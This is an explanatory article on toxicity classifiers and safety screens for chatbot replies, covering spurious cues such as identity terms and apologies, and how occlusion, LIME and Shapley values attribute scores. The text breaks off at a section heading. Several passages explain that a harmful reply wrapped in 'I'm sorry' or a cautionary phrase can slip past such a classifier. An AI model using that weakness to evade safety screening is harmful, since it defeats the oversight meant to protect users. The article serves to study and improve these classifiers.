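# Explaining Which Features Drive a Toxicity Classifier, and Whether Explanations Can Show That Spurious Features Were Removed

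## What a toxicity classifier computes and where it goes wrong

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a text a numerical score for how toxic it is. Websites use these classifiers to sort comments, and AI companies use them to screen messages to and from chatbots. "Toxic" has no settled meaning. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes the best-known toxicity classifier, defines a toxic comment as one that lacks respect or reason and will probably drive other people out of the conversation (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*). For chatbot replies, the word usually means harmful content, such as instructions for a crime.

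Most toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled rather than from written rules, so they can pick up cues that merely accompany toxicity in those examples. The word "gay" becomes such a cue if most of the examples containing it are abusive. Researchers look for these cues with feature-attribution methods, which give each word or passage an attribution score, meaning its contribution to one prediction, and usually show the scores as coloured highlights. If developers retrain a classifier to ignore a cue and the cue is no longer highlighted, whether this proves that the retraining worked depends on how the scores are calculated, and therefore on how the classifier turns words into a number.

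### From words to a logit

Many toxicity classifiers in the research literature are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The usual choices are BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a 2019 variant from Facebook. The encoder first learns general English by filling in missing words in a large amount of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on texts labelled "toxic" or "non-toxic".

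A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. The network looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the other tokens' vectors, in proportions that the network computes separately for each text. As a result, "killed" can have a different vector in "that joke killed me" than in a news report, and a word's effect on the result depends on the words around it.

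At the end the classifier takes one vector *h*, which stands for the whole text, multiplies it by a list of learned weights *w* and adds a constant *b*:

z = w · h + b

The number *z* is the logit, the classifier's raw score for "toxic". Above zero means toxic. A fixed formula, the sigmoid, squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Equal changes in the logit do not produce equal changes in the probability. Raising the logit from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. A feature can therefore change the logit a lot and barely change the probability.

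Training adjusts all the weights to make the probability of the correct label as high as possible across the examples. It doesn't distinguish a word that makes a text toxic from a word that just happens to be there, because it reinforces any pattern that improves the fit.

The score is also only loosely a probability. Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective API, returns a number between 0 and 1. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised these scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, unlike real comment sections. A score of 0.88 does not mean that 88 in 100 such comments are toxic, or that 88 in 100 readers would object. Researchers used cut-offs such as 0.7 to label comments as toxic or not, but they chose the cut-offs study by study and often did not report them.

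A general language model can do the same job without a separate output layer. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with three billion parameters whose input has a fixed opening message and three further parts: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text to judge. A language model computes a logit for every token that could come next. Here the classifier keeps only two of them, for "yes" and for "no", and turns them into a score:

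p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no)))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid with z_yes − z_no in place of *z*, so this difference is the logit of a prompted classifier. The cut-off of 0.5 in *Shieldstral* is equivalent to a cut-off of zero on this logit. *Granite Guardian* (2024) refines the calculation by adding up the probabilities of all the likely next tokens that contain "yes", ignoring capitals and stray spaces, and doing the same for "no", so that variant spellings do not distort the score.

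The question is part of the input, which complicates any explanation. One training example in *Shieldstral* is a message that encourages someone to set a house on fire while people sleep. The message is labelled "yes" when the question is about encouraging physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category of harm. A word that contributes to the answer to one question may therefore contribute nothing to the answer to another.

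### Where the classifiers run in 2026

The digital-rights group EFF traces automated moderation back to spam filters and keyword blacklists, which platforms used for many years before they turned to machine learning. Jigsaw's Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier, launched in 2017. At its peak, by Jigsaw's figures, it handled 500 million requests a day. The New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems, and language model developers used it to filter their training text, removing whatever it flagged.

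Jigsaw's Perspective API is now in its last weeks of service. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the final day, offers no direct help with moving to another tool, and attributes the decision partly to falling demand for a standalone product. Hartmann and colleagues have released the API's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets, so researchers can still study its past behaviour, but only on those texts. After the shutdown, outside researchers will no longer be able to change a word in a sentence and see how the score changes, which is how several methods of explaining a classifier work.

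The large platforms are moving towards language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years and keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals by users whose accounts it has disabled. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of human review requests. Much of this work concerns scams and illegal goods, so toxicity in Jigsaw's sense is only part of it.

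Companies often check chatbot content in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content needing attention in areas such as biology and self-harm. A larger model then reasons in writing about whether that content breaks a written policy. In some launches, this reasoning used as much as 16% of the company's total computing. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning model. Small trained classifiers therefore remain in use, and if one wrongly passes a reply, the larger model may never review it.

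### The data, and how false cues get into them

Research on toxicity classifiers repeatedly uses four kinds of data. Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation collected comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites. About 450,000 of them have identity labels, which record whether a comment mentions any of 24 groups, such as women, Muslims or gay people. HateXplain consists of social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three annotators. The newest kind is labelled chatbot replies. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 28,194 such replies from a security company, each with three labels from people and three from language models.

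Spurious cues can enter a dataset before anyone labels it. Abuse is rare in a random sample of comments, so collectors often search for words associated with it, or sample from heated topics and periods. The search words then become far more common in the toxic part of the data than in toxic speech at large. If a collector finds most of the comments about Muslims by searching for abuse of Muslims, the word "Muslim" will be a good predictor of the toxic label in that dataset.

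Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, report that identity terms, words that name a social group without being slurs, occur in 61% of the toxic texts in Civil Comments and 40% of the non-toxic ones. If a classifier's only input were whether a text contains such a term, then by Bayes' rule the presence of a term would multiply the odds of toxicity by 0.61/0.40, about 1.5, and its absence would multiply them by 0.39/0.60, or 0.65. The two cases differ by about 0.85 in logits, and the classifier would fit these data worse without that gap. A real classifier also uses the rest of the text and may give the term more or less weight, but training still favors using the term whenever the other words leave the toxicity uncertain.

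The same collection contains comments that a classifier relying on group names is liable to misjudge. It may flag "Muslims are being attacked daily," which contains an identity term but is labeled non-toxic, and be too lenient with "What a piece of human garbage," which is toxic but names no group.

Labels also introduce spurious cues. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude or unreasonable and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its instructions to annotators require only one of these conditions. Jigsaw also did not document who the annotators were. So when its classifier scores African-American English too high, outsiders can measure the disparity but cannot tell whether it comes from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. Some developers now clean their labels automatically. The training recipe in *Shieldstral*,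 for instance, discards an example when a language model assigns it a different label. This removes mistakes but does little about a skew among correct labels, such as the one in the example above, where the abusive comments about Muslims are all labelled correctly.

### Two standing examples

In the best-known case, from 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that their own classifier, Perspective, scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, apparently only because they named an identity. Jigsaw published the failure and later ran a public competition on it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. The finding applies to an early version of Perspective, which Jigsaw later retrained several times, often without notice. One such change cut the number of texts rated toxic in a standard test collection by 49%. Later studies still found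 that Perspective flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs too often. Developers who used it to clean their training text therefore lost a disproportionate share of what these communities write.

With chatbot replies, a classifier can make the opposite error and judge a toxic reply harmless. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that"). Refusals are harmless, so in a set of labelled replies, apologies tend to appear with the label "non-toxic". But some replies apologise and give the instructions anyway, and a classifier that has learned to rely on the apology may label them non-toxic too. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example. A user asks how to get onto the dark web, and the chatbot names the software to use, then adds "I must remind you that" the place is risky. The correct label is toxic, but the cautious phrase misled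 a classifier into judging the reply harmless.

In both examples the cue is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with a label in the training data but does not make a text toxic or harmless. The first error silences someone who did nothing wrong, while the second gives a user the harmful answer and is less likely to draw a complaint.

### Classifiers A and B

A real encoder has a hundred million weights or more, and nobody can tell by reading them how "I'm sorry" changes the logit. The two classifiers below, A and B, are invented examples with formulas short enough to check by hand, so we know from the start what each feature does.

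Both take a chatbot reply in the form of three numbers. The strength of the harmful instructions in the reply is *d*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (severe). The number *s* is 1 if the reply contains "I'm sorry" and 0 if it does not, and *c* does the same for "I cannot". The logits are:

A: 6d − 4(s + c − sc)

B: 6d

The bracket in A's formula is 0 when the reply has neither phrase and 1 when it has one or both, because the product *sc* removes the double count. So either phrase alone has the full effect. A classifier could reasonably learn this from refusals, where the two phrases tend to appear together and each is already a good sign of a refusal. B's output doesn't depend on either phrase.

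| Reply | Logit of A | Probability (A) | Logit of B | Probability (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1, neither phrase | 6 | 0.998 | 6 | 0.998 |
| d = 1, both phrases | 2 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.998 |
| d = 0.5, neither phrase | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 |
| d = 0.5, both phrases | −1 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.95 |

Once a reply contains either phrase, A flags it only if 6d is greater than 4, that is, if *d* is above two thirds. B flags any reply with harmful instructions, however weak. (A reply with no harm and no phrases gets a logit of exactly 0 from both and passes, since only a logit above zero counts as toxic. A real classifier would have a negative constant to keep such replies well clear of the line, and the formulas omit it to keep the sums short.)

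Both classifiers flag the severe reply even with the apologies in it, so that result doesn't help identify which one relies on the phrases. The milder reply does distinguish them, because when it contains both phrases, A allows it and B flags it.

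## Telling core features from spurious ones

In classifiers A and B, the feature that should count is obvious, because the harm in a reply depends by construction on *d* alone. In real texts it is less obvious. The claim that a classifier relies on a spurious feature has two parts, that the feature is spurious and that the classifier relies on it. Researchers mean quite different things by "spurious".

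### Three definitions

The simplest definition is statistical. A feature is spuriously correlated with a label if its presence makes the label more or less probable:

P(toxic | feature) ≠ P(toxic)

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, traces this definition to Matt Gardner and colleagues, who concluded in 2021 that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious if the task requires understanding language. They reasoned that the surrounding words can reverse what any word contributes, as "not" does to "amazing". A classifier that relies on these correlations will fail where such reversals are common. The definition is easy to check, but it is so broad that it counts every insult in Civil Comments as spurious, along with the identity terms.

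The causal definition is narrower. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, gives the textbook version: two things appear to be related, but only by coincidence or because some outside factor affects both. For text, the usual check is to imagine changing the feature and leaving everything else alone. If the correct label never changes, the feature does not cause the label, and any correlation between them is spurious. (The correct label is the one a careful reader would give the edited text, whatever the classifier's output.)

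Eisenstein uses invented restaurant reviews to show that neither definition implies the other. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, yet "the pizza was amazing" is still positive if you replace "pizza" with "sushi". Now suppose reviewers write "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing" equally often. Half of the reviews containing "delicious" are positive, so the word by itself doesn't predict the label, but replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the label every time.

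Under the third definition, which concerns stability, a correlation is spurious if it doesn't hold in other data. Eisenstein argues that this definition usually agrees with the causal one, because how often things occur varies more between data sets than what words mean. For example, reviewers in another data set might dislike pizza, but they would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint.

Few researchers explicitly choose between these definitions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. More often, a correlation counted as spurious if it did not hold in new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), did harm when used (28%), or was one a person would not use (18%). Some papers combined several of these definitions. Two papers that both report removing spurious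 features may therefore have removed different kinds of features.

These definitions concern texts and labels, not any particular classifier. Developers could train two classifiers on the same refusals and get one like A and one like B. Something similar happens in practice. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found three cues in a set of sentence pairs that BERT relied on but RoBERTa, trained on the same data, ignored. A correlation in the data is a good reason to test whether a classifier relies on it, but does not establish that it does.

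### Features that matter only in combination

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe a feature's causal effect on a text's correct label. The probability of necessity is the probability that, in a text with both the feature and the label, replacing the feature with something else that fits the sentence would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature to a text with neither would produce the label.

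A director's name in a film review has necessity and sufficiency close to zero, so a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity, because removing it often reverses the meaning of a sentence, but low sufficiency, because adding it does not reliably produce any one label. A classifier has to use "not", and goes wrong only if it ignores the surrounding words when doing so.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this makes nearly everything in language at least slightly spurious, since some context can cancel the effect of almost any word. They suggest treating features with high sufficiency as genuine in practice.

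The distinction affects what happens when developers remove a feature. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then erased information about single features from its internal vectors. Accuracy changed little when they erased an irrelevant cue they had planted, a "!!" at the end of a sentence, but dropped sharply when they erased the number of words the two sentences shared, which matters in combination with other features.

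### Hard cases

An identity term can be irrelevant to judging one sentence's toxicity and necessary for judging another's. "I am a gay man" is harmless, and would be just as harmless with "tall" in place of "gay". But in "gay people should not be allowed to teach", the term names the target, and most readers would no longer find the sentence hateful if "convicted child abusers" replaced "gay people". The ideal classifier would therefore give the term no weight by itself, but would give weight to the combination of a group's name with a demand to exclude that group. Swapping the term and checking that the prediction stays the same is a fair test on "I am a gay man", but it is misleading on the sentence about teaching, because the swap can also change the correct label.

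Bell and Wang point out that people direct a great deal of abuse at minority groups, so the correlation between mentions of these groups and toxicity is true and stable. Under the stability definition, it is therefore not spurious. But a classifier that uses it will penalise innocent mentions of the same groups, and the objection to using it is largely about who is harmed by the errors.

The **apology before harmful instructions** is easier to judge, because adding or deleting "I'm sorry" doesn't change how dangerous the instructions are. The apology can still correlate strongly with a label. In one collection of paired chatbot replies about safety, Ravuru and Srivastava found that an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of one label by 161. "I cannot" needs slightly more care because "cannot" is a negation. "I cannot recommend mixing these two chemicals" is a warning, but without "cannot"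 it becomes advice to mix them. Classifiers A and B avoid this complication, since *d* already measures how harmful the whole reply is.

Whether an apology is a core or spurious feature also depends on the task. If "toxic" means rude, as it roughly does for Jigsaw, then a sincere "I'm sorry, I was wrong" from one commenter to another is evidence that the comment isn't toxic. "I'm sorry" can therefore be a core feature when classifying comments, even though it can be spurious when classifying chatbot replies.

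**Negative emotion** is too broad a category to be wholly core or wholly spurious. Contempt for another commenter helps make a comment disrespectful, but grief about a death or anger about a bus timetable does not. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, note that "unhappy" is negative without being toxic, and that a toxic word can be positive. Their toxicity classifier did worse when restricted to words from sentiment dictionaries than when restricted to words chosen by their own method.

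**Slurs** come closest to making a text toxic on their own, though a news report may quote one and members of a group may use one among themselves. The way researchers collect texts can also hide the connection between slurs and toxicity. Wang and Culotta used tweets that had been collected by searching for words on a list of hate terms. Every tweet in that set contains a listed word, so containing one doesn't help distinguish the toxic tweets from the others.

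That leaves **"idiot"**. Ravuru and Srivastava's automated pipeline listed derogatory terms, with "idiot" and "stupid" as examples, among ten spurious features of Civil Comments. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 percentage points, more than for any other feature on the list. The listing makes sense under the pipeline's statistical definition, since insults do predict the label. By the causal definition it is a mistake: "you idiot" is toxic because of the insult, and a large drop when the insult goes is what a good classifier should show. (The word is not toxic everywhere. "I felt like such an idiot" insults nobody else.)

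### Teaching a program to sort the words

Wang and Culotta tried to automate the sorting of core from spurious features while keeping the causal definition. They call a word "genuine" (core) if one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label, all else being equal. Two annotators applied this test to words that a simple classifier associated strongly with a label. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words and differed mainly when one did not know a slang term or abbreviation.

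The method then looks for natural experiments in the data. For each sentence containing a word, it finds another sentence in which a different word stands in a very similar context, judged by BERT's vectors for the five words on either side. In film reviews, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matches "it's rare to see a movie that", and the labels differ, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A phrase ending in "under the direction of Spielberg" matches one ending in "Kevin", and the labels agree. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of a word is the average difference across its *N* sentences:

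effect = (1/N) × Σ (label of the sentence − label of its match)

Good matches are often missing, so the effect alone is unreliable. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier to sort words into core and spurious, using both the effect and several measures of how close the matches were. They describe 200 to 300 labelled words as enough to train it, but that is how many they had for their two sets of reviews. For toxicity, they had 113 words from Wikipedia comments and 117 from tweets.

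The method's score is the chance that it ranks a random genuine word above a random spurious one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.823 on the comments and 0.686 on the tweets. When trained on one collection and applied to the other, it scored 0.726 on the comments and 0.744 on the tweets. This is accurate enough for drawing up a list for people to check, but not for acting on alone. Deleting the words it ranked as most likely to be spurious raised accuracy on sentences where those words mislead, by up to 20% for the comments and 30% for the tweets.

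The rankings also show how much depends on the annotators. The method classified "idiot" and "stupid" as genuine, along with slurs in the tweets. It ranked "parasites" and "lunatics" among the most spurious words in the comments. The annotators labeled "parasites" genuine and "lunatics" spurious, but another pair of annotators might well label them differently. Because the method gives each word a single label, it cannot represent a term like "gay", whose role changes from sentence to sentence.

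### What happened when the identity terms were replaced

Removing a spurious feature should help if it were only noise. Khani and Liang (2020) tested this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, using about 11,000 Wikipedia comments that contained any of 17 identity terms. They trained one classifier on the original comments and another on comments in which a single placeholder replaced all 17 terms. Each classifier learned from 500 labelled examples, and the figures are averages over 50 runs.

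| Measure | Terms kept | Terms replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all comments | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy when the most misleading term is swapped in | 74.9% | 89.0% |
| Largest gap in accuracy between terms, toxic comments | 70.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Largest gap in accuracy between terms, non-toxic comments | 20.5 points | 1.8 points |

Overall accuracy fell by about one point, and the classifier treated the groups far more equally. But among comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments and fell by 40 on toxic ones. The original classifier had probably caught many of these toxic comments by the word itself. With the placeholder, it could no longer tell "gay" from "straight", so it flagged fewer harmless comments and missed much of the abuse.

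Some of the lost accuracy had come from matching biased labels. Khani and Liang found examples such as "username is gay" marked as toxic, and a classifier that ignores the word "gay" will be scored as wrong on them. They also found comments that are toxic when they are about some groups but not others. In these comments the identity term is necessary in Joshi and colleagues' sense, and replacing it removes real evidence.

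Khani and Liang show that removal can hurt even when neither problem is present. In their example, a model predicts a number rather than a label. The true value is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the core features. A spurious feature, s = z₁ + αz₂, adds no information beyond them. The model has one training example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2, and training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit it.

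Without *s*, the best fit is a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With *s*, the model can fit the example with smaller weights, 1 on z₁ and 1 on *s* (a sum of squares of 2 instead of 4). Writing out *s* shows what this model really computes:

z₁ + s = z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂

The spurious feature *s* therefore gives z₂ a weight of α, even though z₂ never varied in training. The true weight is 2. If α is 2, the model that uses *s* is exactly right, and the model without it is wrong whenever z₂ is not zero. If α is −2, using *s* doubles the error. In a toxicity classifier, z₂ might be a form of hostility that is missing from the training examples but tends to occur alongside identity terms.

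This effect depends on having too few examples to determine the weights. In a separate experiment with images of digits, Khani and Liang found that the gap between the two kinds of model shrank as the training set grew, so their result from 500 comments probably overstates the loss of accuracy for a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands. Some loss may remain even then. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves for a class of regression models that relying on a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. A small fall in ordinary test accuracy is therefore not evidence that a developer removed the wrong feature.

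Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. In a similar example with two spurious features, Khani and Liang's model gives each a weight of 2/3, and when they remove one, the other's weight rises to 1. If a developer deletes "I'm sorry" from the training replies but leaves "I cannot", the classifier could rely more on "I cannot".

### Where the labels "core" and "spurious" come from

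An explanation method can at best show accurately what a classifier relies on. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation would not separate the core features from the spurious ones. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves what produces the outcomes, so improving reliability or faithfulness cannot reveal whether the model gets its answers in the right way.

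Their main example is a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave and colleagues of neural networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. Explanations of the networks' predictions highlighted cloudy areas of the lungs, but also the left/right markers that technicians place on the image. Swapping these markers between images confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanations were faithful, but they presented the markers and the diseased lung in the same way. People could tell which was spurious because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images had come from.

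The same argument applies to toxicity. In classifier A, severe instructions add 6 to the logit and an apology subtracts 4. Both numbers describe A correctly, and nothing about the −4 shows that it is a fault. Similarly, a highlight map that colours "gay" and "idiot" the same red may be equally accurate about both words. A reader who objects to one of the highlights is using knowledge of insults and of gay people that the map doesn't contain.

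Experts can say which features ought to matter, and tests on new data can expose spurious ones. DeGrave's networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis. Oh and Jin accept both methods but point out that they bring in information from outside the explanation. Eisenstein likewise holds that "spurious" can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

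More data can't separate a core feature from a spurious one if the two always occur together. If every harmless reply anyone can collect apologises and no harmful one does, a classifier that detects harm and a classifier that detects missing apologies will make identical predictions on all of them. Telling the classifiers apart requires a case in which the two features disagree. In medicine, that might be a sick patient positioned for the X-ray the way healthy patients usually are, and such a patient may never turn up. For text, such a case is much easier to get, because anyone can write a reply that apologises and then gives the requested instructions, and ask readers whether it is harmful.

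Identity terms are harder to classify as core or spurious, because the answer depends on which new data one tests on. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who want correlations to hold in general rarely specify where. The word "gay" may predict toxicity as well on another news site as it did in the training data, but it probably will not on a forum where gay people talk to each other. Choosing to test on that forum involves judging whose comments the classifier has to get right.

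## Scoring features by deleting text

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature is to remove the feature from a text, run the classifier again and compare the two logits. Four widely used methods start from this idea and differ mainly in what else they delete or change at the same time. That difference alone can change the score of "I'm sorry" in classifier A from 0 to −2.

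### Deleting one piece at a time

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, removes a single word or passage and leaves the rest of the text alone. With *z* for the logit, the result is the deletion score:

deletion score = z(full text) − z(text without the piece)

A positive score means that the piece pushed the classifier towards "toxic", and a negative score means that it pushed the other way.

A chatbot reply with severe instructions and both apologetic phrases has d = s = c = 1, so A's logit is 6 − 4 = 2. Deleting the instructions lowers the logit to −4, so they score 2 − (−4) = 6. Deleting "I'm sorry" leaves it at 2, because "I cannot" is enough to subtract the full 4, so "I'm sorry" scores 0. "I cannot" scores 0 for the same reason. B, which ignores both phrases, gets the same three scores. But deleting both phrases together raises A's logit from 2 to 6.

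If either of two features is enough to produce an effect, deleting only one changes nothing. This redundancy problem affects core features too. In a comment with two insults, each may score close to zero because the other keeps the logit high. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran into the problem in *Why Should I Trust You?* with decision trees that classified product reviews. A procedure that removed words one at a time missed many of the words the trees used, because removing a single word often had no effect.

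Some versions of occlusion measure something other than the logit. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Here, a negative score marks a word that misleads the classifier. One of their most negative scores went to "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise. The method is useful for analysing errors, but it requires the correct label, which a deletion score in logits does not.

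The obvious remedy for redundancy is to delete pieces in combination. A text with *n* pieces has 2ⁿ possible subsets, which is 8 for the reply above and about a million for a 20-word sentence. The practical questions are which subsets to try and how to reduce the results to one number per piece.

### LIME: fitting a simple formula to random deletions

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works as follows:

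1. Represent the text as a list of its distinct words, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each that is missing.
2. Delete random sets of words, thousands of times over, and run the classifier on what remains.
3. Give each shortened text a weight according to how close it is to the original: weight = exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the two lists and σ is a width that the user sets.
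4. Find the linear formula g = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ that best predicts the classifier's outputs, with closer texts counting for more. The *z*s here are the ones and zeros from step 1, and the *w*s are the attribution scores.

The reply above has only eight subsets, so sampling is unnecessary. The table lists A's logit for each subset, next to the prediction of the linear formula that fits best when all eight are weighted equally.

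| Pieces kept | Logit of A | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −1 |
| instructions | 6 | 5 |
| "I'm sorry" | −4 | −3 |
| "I cannot" | −4 | −3 |
| instructions, "I'm sorry" | 2 | 3 |
| instructions, "I cannot" | 2 | 3 |
| both phrases | −4 | −5 |
| everything | 2 | 1 |

With equal weights, each piece's score is the average logit of the four texts that contain it minus the average of the four that don't. For "I'm sorry", the score is −1 − 1 = −2. The complete formula is −1 + 6d − 2s − 2c, so the scores are 6, −2 and −2.

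For the full reply, the formula predicts 1, but A gives 2. They differ because A subtracts 4 if either phrase is present and nothing more if both are, which a formula that adds up separate contributions cannot express. The best-fitting formula is off by exactly 1 on every row. It is too low when the reply has both phrases or neither, and too high when it has one. The score of −2 is an average of two effects, −4 when "I cannot" is absent and 0 when it is present. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure how well the formula fits and show this to the user. A highlight map of the scores alone does not include this measure.

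The score also depends on the proximity weights. If every missing piece halves a text's weight, the score of "I'm sorry" shrinks from −2 to −1.33. The more steeply the weights fall, the more the fit depends on texts with only one deletion, and the closer the score gets to the deletion score of 0. The width σ therefore determines how much of the redundancy problem comes back.

LIME also keeps explanations short by limiting the number of words in the formula, to ten in most of the original experiments. With a limit of one, the explanation of this reply would include the instructions and leave out both apologies. A word may therefore be missing from a LIME explanation simply because it was less important than the words included.

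LIME can still expose spurious features that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

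### Shapley values: averaging over every order

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to the predictions of models under the name SHAP. The pieces of the text are the players and the logit is what they win together. One starts from an empty text, adds the pieces one by one and notes how much each changes the logit when it arrives. Since this depends on the order, one averages over all *n*! orders:

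φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ over orders [z(pieces before i, and i) − z(pieces before i)]

Many orders put the same pieces before *i*, so one can also sum over subsets *S* of the other pieces:

φᵢ = Σ over S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [z(S and i) − z(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in *S* come before *i*.

The three pieces of the reply can be added in six orders. Adding "I'm sorry" lowers the logit by 4 in the three orders where it comes before "I cannot" and changes nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is the average, −2. "I cannot" also gets −2, and the instructions add 6 in every order. The values 6, −2 and −2 sum to 2, the logit of the full reply, because A's logit for the empty text is 0.

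Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores, plus the output for the empty text, add up to the prediction. Absent features score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, no matter which other features are present, that feature's score does not fall.

This makes Shapley values a principled way to share out credit, but they don't predict what a deletion will do. A classifier with the formula 6d − 2s − 2c would get the same Shapley values as A on this reply, but deleting "I'm sorry" would raise its logit by 2 and leave A's unchanged. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also shows that a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when the output is sensitive to it.

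Computing the values exactly takes 2ⁿ runs of the classifier. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, fits a linear formula to a sample of subsets as LIME does, but weights a subset with *k* of the *n* pieces by

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, which forces the formula to be exactly right on both. With ten pieces, a subset containing one piece or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five gets 0.0014. LIME favours texts close to the original, while KernelSHAP favours nearly empty texts just as much as nearly complete ones.

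On the example, KernelSHAP fits 6d − 2s − 2c with no constant. Unlike LIME's formula, this one is exact for the full reply, but it is off by 2 on each of the four subsets that contain exactly one apology. The scores match LIME's because of the equal weights and the tiny example. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not produce Shapley values.

Shapley values also depend on how a missing piece is defined. Lundberg and Lee define the value of a subset as the model's average output over all inputs that contain it. Under that definition, a feature can get a nonzero score even if the classifier doesn't use it. Suppose half of all replies contain severe instructions (d = 1) and the rest contain none, but only 10% of replies with "I'm sorry" contain them. B's average logit is then 3 over all replies, 0.6 over the apologetic ones and 6 over the harmful ones. In a harmful reply that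 apologises, "I'm sorry" contributes 0.6 − 3 = −2.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after the instructions. Its score is the average of the two, −1.2, although B ignores the phrase.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, KernelSHAP avoids this by default. It fills in missing features from a fixed reference input that represents "no information", and so treats features as independent of each other. "I'm sorry" then gets an attribution of 0 for B, which is correct if the aim is to find out what B uses. However, the classifier has to score combinations of words that may never occur together.

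### Sampling and Occlusion: deleting a phrase in varied surroundings

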